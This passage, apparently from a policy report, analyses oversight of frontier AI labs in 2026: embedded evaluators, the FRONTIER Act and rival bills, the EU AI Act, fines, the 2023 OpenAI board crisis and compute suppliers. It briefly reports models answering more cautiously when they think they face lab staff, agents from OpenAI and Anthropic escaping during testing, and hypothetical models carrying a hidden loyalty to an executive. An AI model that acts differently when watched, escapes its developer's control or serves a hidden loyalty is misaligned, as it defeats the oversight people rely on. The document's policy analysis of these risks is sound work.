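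Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and Accenture each expected to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building evaluation capacity. It acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to keep consulting strictly separate from auditing.

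Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), looks stronger. Six METR employees are getting access similar to what Anthropic's own risk team has. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre Claude a METR* reports that they can learn almost anything except user data, legal information and details of model architecture. METR will publish its conclusions, and Anthropic may redact only material in categories agreed in advance. Anthropic is sorting other evaluators into three tiers, and some will need its permission to publish.

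OpenAI has moved more slowly. In October it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It had also just dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. That matters because auditors need people to explain what the documents mean. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents can do no more than an auditor with none.

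### The dispute over publication

Amodei had written that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed their editorial independence. Yet in private negotiations, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications as late as 5 October, two people told Reuters for *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to a rival. The companies and evaluators also discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

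Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods and conclusions and decided what to publish. Anthropic kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied wanting approval over whole reports. It redacts confidential information but lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

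Barring evaluators from working at two labs would protect trade secrets, but it would also make each evaluator more dependent on one company. It would also keep auditors from comparing companies, which Brundage and colleagues consider one of the main benefits of outside auditing. In September, more than 200 researchers signed a public letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

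METR's next review of Anthropic, which the company had commissioned before the embedding plan, shows that an outside reviewer can publish findings that are awkward for the company. METR examined internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed staff. The review came close to a level 2 audit in duration and access, though it dealt mainly with the speed of AI development. In November METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that the company's public risk report had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic's chief executive had just called for a slower pace.

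However, the public version is heavily redacted. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it omits some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up too. The second reason is a serious one for keeping the details from competitors, but it doesn't explain why a regulator bound to secrecy shouldn't see them.

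Lilian Edwards, a professor of law, told Krywko that embedded evaluators who share an office and a social life with the staff are headed for "cultural capture". Models may also behave differently for embedded evaluators. Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, found that models answered slightly more cautiously, on average, when they believed they were talking to an AI lab's employees. An evaluator who appears to a model as an employee may therefore see more cautious answers than other users do.

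A voluntary arrangement also lets the company choose its inspectors. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. Government inspectors can also stop publishing their findings. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a report that US officials had told the government's testing unit to pause publishing its model reviews.

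### Whether anyone audits the chief executive

These arrangements were written mainly to catch risks other than abuse by a company's own leaders. The accord mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that break into other systems. Brundage and colleagues list misuse by malicious actors, unintended behaviour, poor information security and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI.

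SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A chief executive who personally directs a model's attack on a rival is providing that oversight, so the attack would apparently fall outside the definition. A bloodless takeover of a government might not qualify either.

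A related weakness is that each company writes its own framework. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz recounts the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework" contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. If Calvin is right, an auditor could truthfully report that Anthropic had followed this framework without learning anything about how its leaders use the company's strongest models.

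Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its internal models, its use of compute and how it makes decisions. At level 3, auditors should find any large training run the company had not disclosed. At level 4, they should also find small ones, as well as copies of a model with the safeguards removed. Auditors with these powers could look for abuse by executives if someone added such abuse to the list of risks.

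The auditor would also need to report to someone else. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors in draft findings, which is fair in an ordinary audit but would warn a guilty executive. They would send full reports to executives and the board, and to regulators only in some cases. The accord's board committee has authority over the chief executive, but the accord doesn't specify what the committee must do with a serious finding. METR's right to publish is more useful here because it bypasses management. But an executive could try to hide a plan by involving the company's lawyers, since METR has no access to legal information.

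Although a developer can end a voluntary arrangement when the contract allows, it can't cancel an audit required by Illinois law. It can, however, ask Congress to override state law. Anthropic has shared a draft bill that would replace significant parts of the states' AI laws with federal rules. Mowshowitz considers the draft stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the FRONTIER Act, which is already before Congress, and doubts that passing Anthropic's bill would be better than passing nothing.

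## Licences and powers to stop a model: the 2026 bills in Congress and the EU's AI Act

The state laws and voluntary agreements let outsiders inspect an AI company but don't give them the power to halt a model. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's rival draft would both create that power for emergencies. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further by requiring companies to get permission before training an advanced model. The European Union can already restrict models sold in its market, and may soon open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

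A government can step in at several points:

- Permission before training. A company needs a permit to start building a model, so the government can refuse before the model exists.
- Permission before release. A company may build the model but may not offer it to customers until the government approves. Airliners need this kind of permission, and the 737 MAX got it while Boeing was withholding information.
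- Licensing of verifiers. The government licenses the firms that inspect developers, and the developers need no licence themselves.
- Emergency stop. Nobody needs permission, but the government can halt a model that seems about to cause serious harm.

A regulator that acts early knows little about the model and will hold up a lot of harmless work, but one that waits for better evidence may act too late.

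### The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, as Baeza Garcia reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). It combines licensed verifiers with an emergency stop. The text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts companies by size, and each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it:

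| Tier | Which companies | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Any that has begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations) | Publish a report when releasing a model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a yearly compliance auditor; report regularly on risks from internal use |
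| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough |

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill but points out that a company enters the top tier only if it passes both the revenue and the spending threshold. One that spent far more than $10 billion on research before selling anything would escape that tier. This gap is awkward because the bill is meant to cover internal use, and a company that keeps its models to itself may have little revenue from them. King also objects that officials can raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even though developers keep finding ways to get the same capabilities from less computation.

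Large developers also have to file a yearly statement of who owns them, and may not train or run a frontier model without one. The bill gives officials no power to refuse a properly completed statement, and the penalty for not having one is $10,000 a day, so the requirement is weaker than a licence.

The verifiers have more substantial powers. They can see systems and unredacted records and talk to staff. They report at least every six months to the company and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time, so executives can't soften a bad report before the government reads it. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

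The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if the models it approved turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had reported the weakness and the developer failed to fix it. Bova's scheme similarly takes money back from auditors who miss an unsafe company. The Under Secretary can also order another assessment to check an earlier one, much as the colleges in Gujarat checked auditors' findings.

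But the developer chooses and pays its verifier. King expects competition to reward good work, since no developer wants a verifier known to be slow or incompetent, and the Commerce Department can decertify bad ones. Competition and the threat of decertification did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest. The bill leaves conflict-of-interest rules to the Under Secretary and does not stop a developer from replacing a strict verifier with a more lenient one.

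The verifier's standard is also lenient. Safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and a company that hopes to cure diseases can claim enormous benefits.

### Forty-five days without a judge

Under section 8 of the bill, the Secretary of Commerce can suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The procedure has several steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk and issues a provisional order. The company normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if there is no time.
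2. The company has ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary, or an officer whom the Secretary chooses, must decide within 30 days of the request.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the model off, the Secretary must make a full written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days. Each renewal requires a new finding.
4. The company can then go to the federal district court in Washington. The order stays in force unless the court suspends it, and the court can overturn it only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

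One official can keep a model off for 45 days before a judge examines the reasons, unless the company claims that the law itself is unconstitutional. Congress gets a copy of each order within three days but has no vote on it.

An order also covers modified copies of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. This would help against a secret loyalty that each model passes to its successor.

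However, the Secretary can act only on a "catastrophic risk", which the bill defines almost as narrowly as California does, with the same thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Theft or extortion directed by an executive would again fall outside the definition. One clause could still apply to a chief executive, because it covers a model that helps with making a cyber weapon, no matter who asks, if that help is unavailable to the public.

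The list of incidents that companies must report has a similar weakness, because it mostly covers cases where the developer is the victim, such as unauthorised changes to a model's weights and models that deceive their developer. A hidden loyalty planted on the chief executive's orders is an authorised change, and it deceives everybody except the chief executive. Congress could add hidden loyalties to the list without changing the rest of the bill.

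The bill would also remove some existing checks. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, it overrides state rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, including those of California, New York and Illinois. State attorneys general could still receive the federal reports and sue companies that break the federal rules. An earlier draft had a broader override, which King says more than 200 state legislators from 42 states opposed. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called that draft "net-negative as written" but considers the FRONTIER Act by far the best AI safety bill yet introduced.

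The House has referred the bill to two committees. If Congress has not passed it by 3 January 2027, when the present Congress ends, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Anthropic's alternative

Anthropic's draft bill would leave the decision to a judge. The company's representatives had been showing it to members of Congress, according to a 16 October Politico story relayed by CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. At that point the draft had no bill number or committee.

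The Commerce Department could ask the federal district court in Washington to suspend a model that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the same thresholds as in the FRONTIER Act. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. No other federal body could suspend a model. Developers would pay registered evaluators, but the payment could not depend on what the evaluators found. An evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it.

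Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can shut down a model before the company argues its case, whereas under Anthropic's draft the model keeps running until the government has persuaded a judge. Waiting for a judge may allow more harm if the danger is real, but with an immediate shutdown the company loses up to 45 days of business from its most valuable product, even if the Secretary is mistaken or is punishing it for its politics. Court approval need not take long, because federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours when necessary.

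Judges also hold office for life, whereas the president can dismiss the Secretary of Commerce. By Madison's reasoning, this makes judges harder for the company or the White House to influence. But a judge can't act until the Commerce Department brings a case, so neither bill offers much protection if the company has captured the department or the president has told it to do nothing. Letting state attorneys general or the verifiers petition the court would provide another way to bring a case.

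Bullock called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's proposal would override certain state laws. Anthropic had written in June that states should keep their full authority unless there was a strong federal law, so the proposal is consistent with that position only if it counts as strong.

### Permission to train

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently forbid AI that surpasses humans across most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also put other advanced AI under a new cabinet department. Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 23 September 2026 and Casar in the House the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The bill covers models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The department's secretary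 would adjust the figure every year.

Under the bill, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered model, or deploy an unreleased one, until the department had its staff and rules in place. After that, companies would need authorisation to develop advanced models and separate approval to deploy them, as Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet or disable it. Labs would have to give the secretary complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026).

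The Office of Sen. Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* lists pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if their models became too dangerous to handle, and says that none has taken meaningful steps to honour them. Under a permit requirement, companies would no longer decide for themselves whether a model is too dangerous.

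This bill also comes closest to naming the danger of a coup. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Sanders and Casar published three weeks before the bill, counts as superintelligence any system capable of disempowering humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". A company could not defend such a system by showing that it obeyed its owner, because the definition depends on what the system can do. But it is difficult to establish what a model can do before anyone has trained it. The department would have to decide on a permit using the company's plans and the abilities of earlier models, then test the new model during training.

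A department with access to every lab and the final decision on every large training run would itself be powerful. Its secretary would serve the president, who could use permits to reward friendly companies. The bill provides for a board of independent experts, but only to give advice.

Both versions are in committee. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported in September that the bill faced long odds in a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won a majority, and Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause to be on the agenda from the first day. Wilkins is unsure whether moderate Democrats would vote for the bill. President Trump would probably veto it, since his Executive Order 14409, according to The Standard, rules out mandatory licensing before a model's release.

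### What the EU can do already

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models and ask for access to them. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover and order it to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports that a unit of 36 people has to do this work.

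The first test came from the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office some documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, or possibly in January (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). As of 6 December, the Commission had said publicly only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

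It isn't clear that the AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing, because the Act exempts research, testing and development of models before they go on the market or into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" doesn't cover testing, and that an agent escaping during development has hardly been put into service. A Commission official agreed that the AI Office won't police testing as such, but argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

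Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, reads the Act more broadly. It argues that the Act can apply as soon as a company releases a system to its own staff, or when people in the EU use the system's output, even if the system runs abroad. The Act's text partly supports this reading, because it requires developers of the riskiest models to assess dangers from the models' development as well as from their sale and use.

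Which of these readings a court adopted would determine whether the Act could restrain a chief executive who misuses an unreleased model. Under Scannell's reading, the Act would not apply. Under the Commission's, it would apply only after the model had caused trouble outside the company, and a secretly loyal model may cause none until the decisive moment. Apollo's reading would bring the model under the Act earlier, but the company could still classify most of its internal use as research, since a model that writes code for its successor, for example, is doing development work. MLex (2026) reported in September that lawmakers were already discussing whether to extend the Act to cover testing.

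The Commission also has to consider how the US government will react. Bloomberg notes that Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. A developer that can't get rid of the AI Office might therefore persuade its own government to pressure the office.

### How much a fine can deter

Suppose a company would gain G by breaking a rule and would pay a fine F with probability p. On average it would pay pF, so a company that cares only about money will obey if pF is greater than G.

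Take a company that earns $68 billion a year, about what Anthropic would earn at its rate in the third quarter of 2026, and give it a one-in-five chance of having to pay:

| Penalty | Fine | Largest gain it deters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A single fine of $1 million | $1 million | $200,000 |
| FRONTIER Act, one violation that lasts a year, at $1 million a day | $365 million | $73 million |
| EU maximum, 3 per cent of turnover | $2.04 billion | $408 million |

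The company earns $1 million in less than eight minutes, so a single fine of that size is trivial. The EU's maximum fine of $2.04 billion would deter most ordinary corner-cutting. But the maximum can be much smaller for a fast-growing company, because the AI Act bases it on turnover in the preceding financial year. If this company had earned a twelfth as much the year before, the maximum would be about $170 million.

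A company that defies an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act can be fined up to $10 million a day. That is about 5 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $186 million a day, so if most of its income came from the suspended model, paying the fine would be cheaper than obeying. The drafters evidently expected this, because the Act also requires a court to order the company to comply and allows up to ten years in prison for anyone who wilfully breaks an emergency order.

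Fines do not deter someone who expects to escape the law for good. Suppose a chief executive plans to seize control of a government and thinks the plan has a 90 per cent chance of success. If it succeeds, nobody will be able to collect a fine. Even if the company were certain to pay the EU's maximum of $2.04 billion after a failure, the expected fine would be $204 million, which is very little for control of a country. Multiplying the maximum by ten would raise the expected fine to $2.04 billion, which is still very little. An executive who is sure of success expects to pay nothing, however large the fine.

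The same reasoning applies to prison, and to the "corporate death penalty" in the sponsors' summary of the superintelligence bill. Deterrence depends on what people expect, so an executive who expects to seize power ignores the penalty even if they are mistaken.

Penalties can still deter people earlier in such a plan, while the courts are working normally. A chief executive has to hide a training run or mislead a verifier months before taking power, and needs help to do it. An engineer asked to falsify records gains much less from the plan than the chief executive and may think it will fail. A prison sentence could deter that engineer, but the FRONTIER Act reserves prison for people who break emergency orders. The penalty for misleading a verifier is a fine on the company.

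### Whether licences protect the leaders

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Congress to create an agency to license the most powerful models. Many people suspected that OpenAI, as a market leader, wanted licences to keep others out.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that the cost of training a capable model was falling too quickly for a government to control who did it. They added that licences would leave society dependent on a few companies' models, so one flaw could affect many products at once. Jeremy Howard, a founder of the research group fast.ai, warned in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that people with full access to the strongest models would gain power over everyone else. He preferred to regulate how people use AI. Tom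 Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, wrote in *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2023) that licences can strengthen dominant companies. He thought regulators could impose the useful conditions of a licence without requiring companies to hold one.

Howard's warning is the most relevant to abuse of power because it describes exclusive access. A licence that keeps out competitors who might have caught up with a dominant developer makes the original problem worse.

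The FRONTIER Act largely avoids this. It roughly follows Wheeler's advice, since developers need no licence and the heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $5 billion in revenue. Verification also costs little compared with the chips and data centres that already keep newcomers out.

The objection is stronger against the superintelligence bill. During the pause, companies could apparently keep selling models they had already released, while a rival without a good model could not train one. The threshold is low enough to catch many smaller developers, and later a new company would have to convince a government department before it could start. Supporters could reply that a pause also stops the leaders from pulling further ahead, which matters if AI is speeding up its own development. This is reasonable if the department can enforce the pause inside the leading labs.

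Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about cost has proved partly right, because open-weight models now trail the leading models by only months. But they were arguing against trying to keep dangerous AI out of everyone's hands. A government that wants to restrain dominant developers has only a few companies to watch, and the enormous data centres they need are hard to hide.

### Models that never leave the company

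OpenAI ran GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it to the public in March 2023. A law requiring permission only before release would not have applied during those months. A 2025 US Senate bill took this approach, with fines of at least $1 million a day for deploying an advanced system in commerce without meeting its conditions.

Such a rule can even encourage a company to keep its best models to itself, because each new condition on release makes releasing a model less attractive. Commercial pressure favours release, since a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in spending commitments has to sell something, but it could sell an older model and use its best one to run its own business.

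| | Permission needed before training | Permission needed before release | Reach over unreleased models | Who can order a stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | No | No | Verifiers review internal use, and emergency orders can halt it | Secretary of Commerce |
| Anthropic's draft | None reported | None reported | A court can suspend use as well as release | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
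| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Yes | Yes | Permits and monitoring from the start of development | New federal department |
| EU AI Act | No | No | Disputed | European Commission, within the EU market |

Training permits apply most broadly, because a company needs one whether or not it intends to sell the model. But a training permit doesn't control how the company uses the finished model. An executive could obtain a permit for a medical research model, train it as described, and then use it to plan an attack on a competitor. The government would need to keep monitoring how the company used the model.

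The FRONTIER Act provides for some of this. A large developer must explain in its published framework how it decides whether to use a model internally. It must also send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, unless they agree on another schedule. Because the company writes these summaries, they would be more likely to reveal carelessness than a plot. A licensed verifier with access to systems and staff could compare them with what is running, if it knew where to look. The developer's cloud providers can independently measure how much compute it uses, even if it hasn't told the government about a model.

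## Dividing control of compute: Microsoft's hold on OpenAI and proposals for shared keys

A cloud provider that can measure a developer's use of compute can also cut off that compute, and it needs no new legislation to do so. OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft give the best evidence of how a supplier uses this power, because Elon Musk's lawsuit against both companies made many of their internal messages public.

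### A dismissal that lasted four days

In 2023 OpenAI was a nonprofit with a profit-making subsidiary, and the nonprofit's board governed both. On Friday 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. OpenAI (2023) said he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors and had made it harder for them to do their job. Four directors made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist, and three independent members who held no shares in the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

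On paper this was a strong check, since the directors needed nobody else's consent. Microsoft had promised OpenAI about $13 billion but had no seat on the board. It learned of the firing only minutes before Altman did, according to GeekWire's review of the court documents. The board was much weaker at detecting problems. Toner and McCauley had learned of ChatGPT's launch a year earlier from screenshots on social media.

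By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him, and it was ready to register on Monday morning. Microsoft put the cost of absorbing OpenAI's team at roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and the shares they stood to lose. On Sunday night its chief executive, Satya Nadella, publicly offered to hire Altman. By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors reversed the decision and resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). In a letter quoted by Fortune (2023), the employees claimed that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced Altman's return, and three of the four directors left the board.

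Toner testified in May 2026 that Microsoft's offer had "significantly increased the credibility" of the staff's threat to leave and so strengthened Altman's position (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). Sutskever had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", but then signed a letter supporting his return. He told the court that he had wanted to save the company from destruction (Fortune, 2026). The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but using it would have left the company with almost no staff.

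Compute gave Microsoft further leverage over OpenAI. Albergotti (2023), in *OpenAI has received just a fraction of Microsoft's $10 billion investment*, reported that weekend that Microsoft was providing much of its latest investment as cloud computing, in instalments. Microsoft also had rights to OpenAI's technology and could have kept running the existing models if the partnership had collapsed. The messages that GeekWire describes contain no threat to withhold compute, and Microsoft had little need to make one because the staff were ready to leave.

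Microsoft then had a say in who joined the new board. Altman texted its executives to ask about candidates, and Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google Cloud, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. He told the court that both had ties to Microsoft's competitors, according to a later GeekWire report. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of the people Nadella suggested had a background in safety, Nadella replied that he hadn't thought safety was the problem. He also pointed out that the board could have ignored him.

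The court never decided whether Microsoft had acted improperly, because the jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Musk's lawyers chose to file documents that helped their case, but the sequence of events is not in dispute.

The directors weakened their position by explaining so little. They gave no public example of Altman's lack of candour, and the day after they dismissed him, OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or safety. Employees could not tell whether Altman had crossed an agreed line of the kind Weingast describes, and they had a lot of money at stake. If the board had published proof of a crime, more of them might have taken its side. But a board that suspects a secret loyalty may have little proof to publish.

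The staff's threat worked because OpenAI could not function without them. If AI systems did most of the work, a board could dismiss a chief executive without losing the company, provided the systems obeyed the board. If they obeyed the chief executive instead, the board would be weaker than it was in 2023.

### What the restructuring changed

OpenAI reorganised on 28 October 2025. Its commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, a profit-making company with a legal duty to pursue a stated public purpose. The nonprofit kept about 26 per cent of the shares and Microsoft had about 27 per cent. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have opposed the plan, and they used that power to extract conditions. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists several that bear on control:

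- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and ignore shareholders' profits.
- The nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of a model, even one that passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair sits only on the nonprofit's board but receives the information that the company's directors regularly get.

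OpenAI's signed agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) also gives the state some oversight of the company. OpenAI must give the state 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control or gives up its sole right to appoint directors. The attorney general can hire experts to review such a change at OpenAI's expense. A San Francisco court settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone, so OpenAI would find it much harder to escape than a contract with an auditor. But the notice requirement covers changes to the company's structure, and an executive could misuse a model without making any.

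The nonprofit's power to remove the company's directors is weaker than it looks because the two boards are almost the same. In May 2026 the nonprofit had eight directors, including Altman, and seven of them also sat on the company's board, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. The exception was Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the safety committee. To remove the company's board, most of the nonprofit's directors would have to vote to remove themselves. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* reports that Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise opposition to the restructuring, raised the problem of overlapping boards when the deal closed. Delaware gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who serves only the nonprofit, but most directors would still sit on both boards.

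The safety committee may be more useful. Delaware's conditions mention halting releases, but that would not hinder an executive who uses an unreleased model. The California agreement is broader, since it promises the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions in developing and deploying models. A determined committee could read that as covering internal use. The nonprofit's board, which includes Altman, chooses the committee's members.

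### Whether Microsoft would cut OpenAI off

Microsoft used to have much more control over OpenAI. Its first investment, $1 billion in 2019, made it OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and gave it an effective veto over mergers and changes to OpenAI's structure. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that Microsoft had never rejected a request for approval, according to GeekWire's account of the trial.

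Under the 2025 deal, Microsoft lost its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new cloud business, though OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's services. Six days later OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. In April 2026 the partners loosened their terms again. OpenAI can now sell its products through any cloud provider, and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft's stake in OpenAI had fallen to 24 per cent by September 2026, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026).

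Microsoft could still do serious damage by refusing service, but OpenAI would have other suppliers to turn to, which it lacked in 2023. Microsoft would also harm itself. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter that ended on 30 September, about 11 per cent of Microsoft's revenue. At the end of that quarter, OpenAI still owed Microsoft $7.2 billion for earlier business, according to Infobae. Microsoft might struggle to collect that debt after cutting OpenAI off, though the debt is not additional revenue. Microsoft's 24 per cent stake in OpenAI is also worth about $204 billion at the $852 billion valuation that Luciano-Adams gives for May. With so much to lose, Microsoft would want very strong evidence before refusing service.

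Microsoft's past dealings with OpenAI suggest that it acts to protect its own business. In 2023 it used its influence to bring back OpenAI's chief executive and to keep people with ties to its competitors off OpenAI's board. According to Quartz (2026), it considered suing OpenAI and Amazon in 2026 because it thought a $50 billion cloud deal between them infringed its exclusive rights. It would probably act quickly against an OpenAI executive who attacked Microsoft's systems or tried to escape a contract. There is less reason to expect it to give up $10 billion a quarter to protect a foreign government or one of OpenAI's rivals.

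A cloud provider would also have to know about the abuse. It can see how many chips a customer is using, but often not what for. Engineers working inside a developer can notice an odd training run that a billing department would miss. Microsoft once had a better view, because its 2023 agreement let it place 20 engineers inside OpenAI. Nadella accepted in court that this would make one in ten of OpenAI's engineers a Microsoft employee.

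The licence is a different kind of check, because OpenAI does not have exclusive access to its models as long as Microsoft can run them too. The published terms don't specify how soon Microsoft receives a new model, so OpenAI could still have exclusive access for a while. The licence also does not protect against a secret loyalty built into a model, because Microsoft's copy would have it too.

### Anthropic's several suppliers

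Anthropic has spread its dependence more widely. It has promised roughly $512 billion to Broadcom, Google, SpaceX's AI unit and Amazon, with no company due more than about a third. Google and Amazon are also investors in Anthropic, and Google and SpaceX make models that compete with Claude.

Having several suppliers protects Anthropic from bullying by any one of them, which matters because a competitor that controlled all its compute could ruin it for commercial reasons. But it also makes each supplier less effective as a check. If Google withdrew, Anthropic would lose a lot of capacity but carry on with the rest. Like Weingast's two groups, several suppliers would have to act together to stop an abuse by Anthropic's leaders, and each would prefer the others to go first. The first to refuse loses its revenue from Anthropic, and another may pick up the contract.

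His solution was to agree on a limit in advance. Every supplier could put the same clause in its contracts, suspending service if a court finds, for example, that a developer has hidden a model from its regulator. Each supplier would then know that the others had to suspend service too. Suppliers that agreed among themselves to boycott a customer could violate competition law, so it would be safer for a legislature to write the clause.

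The suppliers' motives are hard to predict because their roles are mixed. Google both invests in Anthropic and competes with it. If Anthropic stopped working, Google would lose money on its investment but gain customers, so it may be slow to act or act too readily.

No such check applies to Google's own AI. Google designs its own chips and owns its data centres, so no cloud provider can refuse it service.

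### Chips that need permission to run

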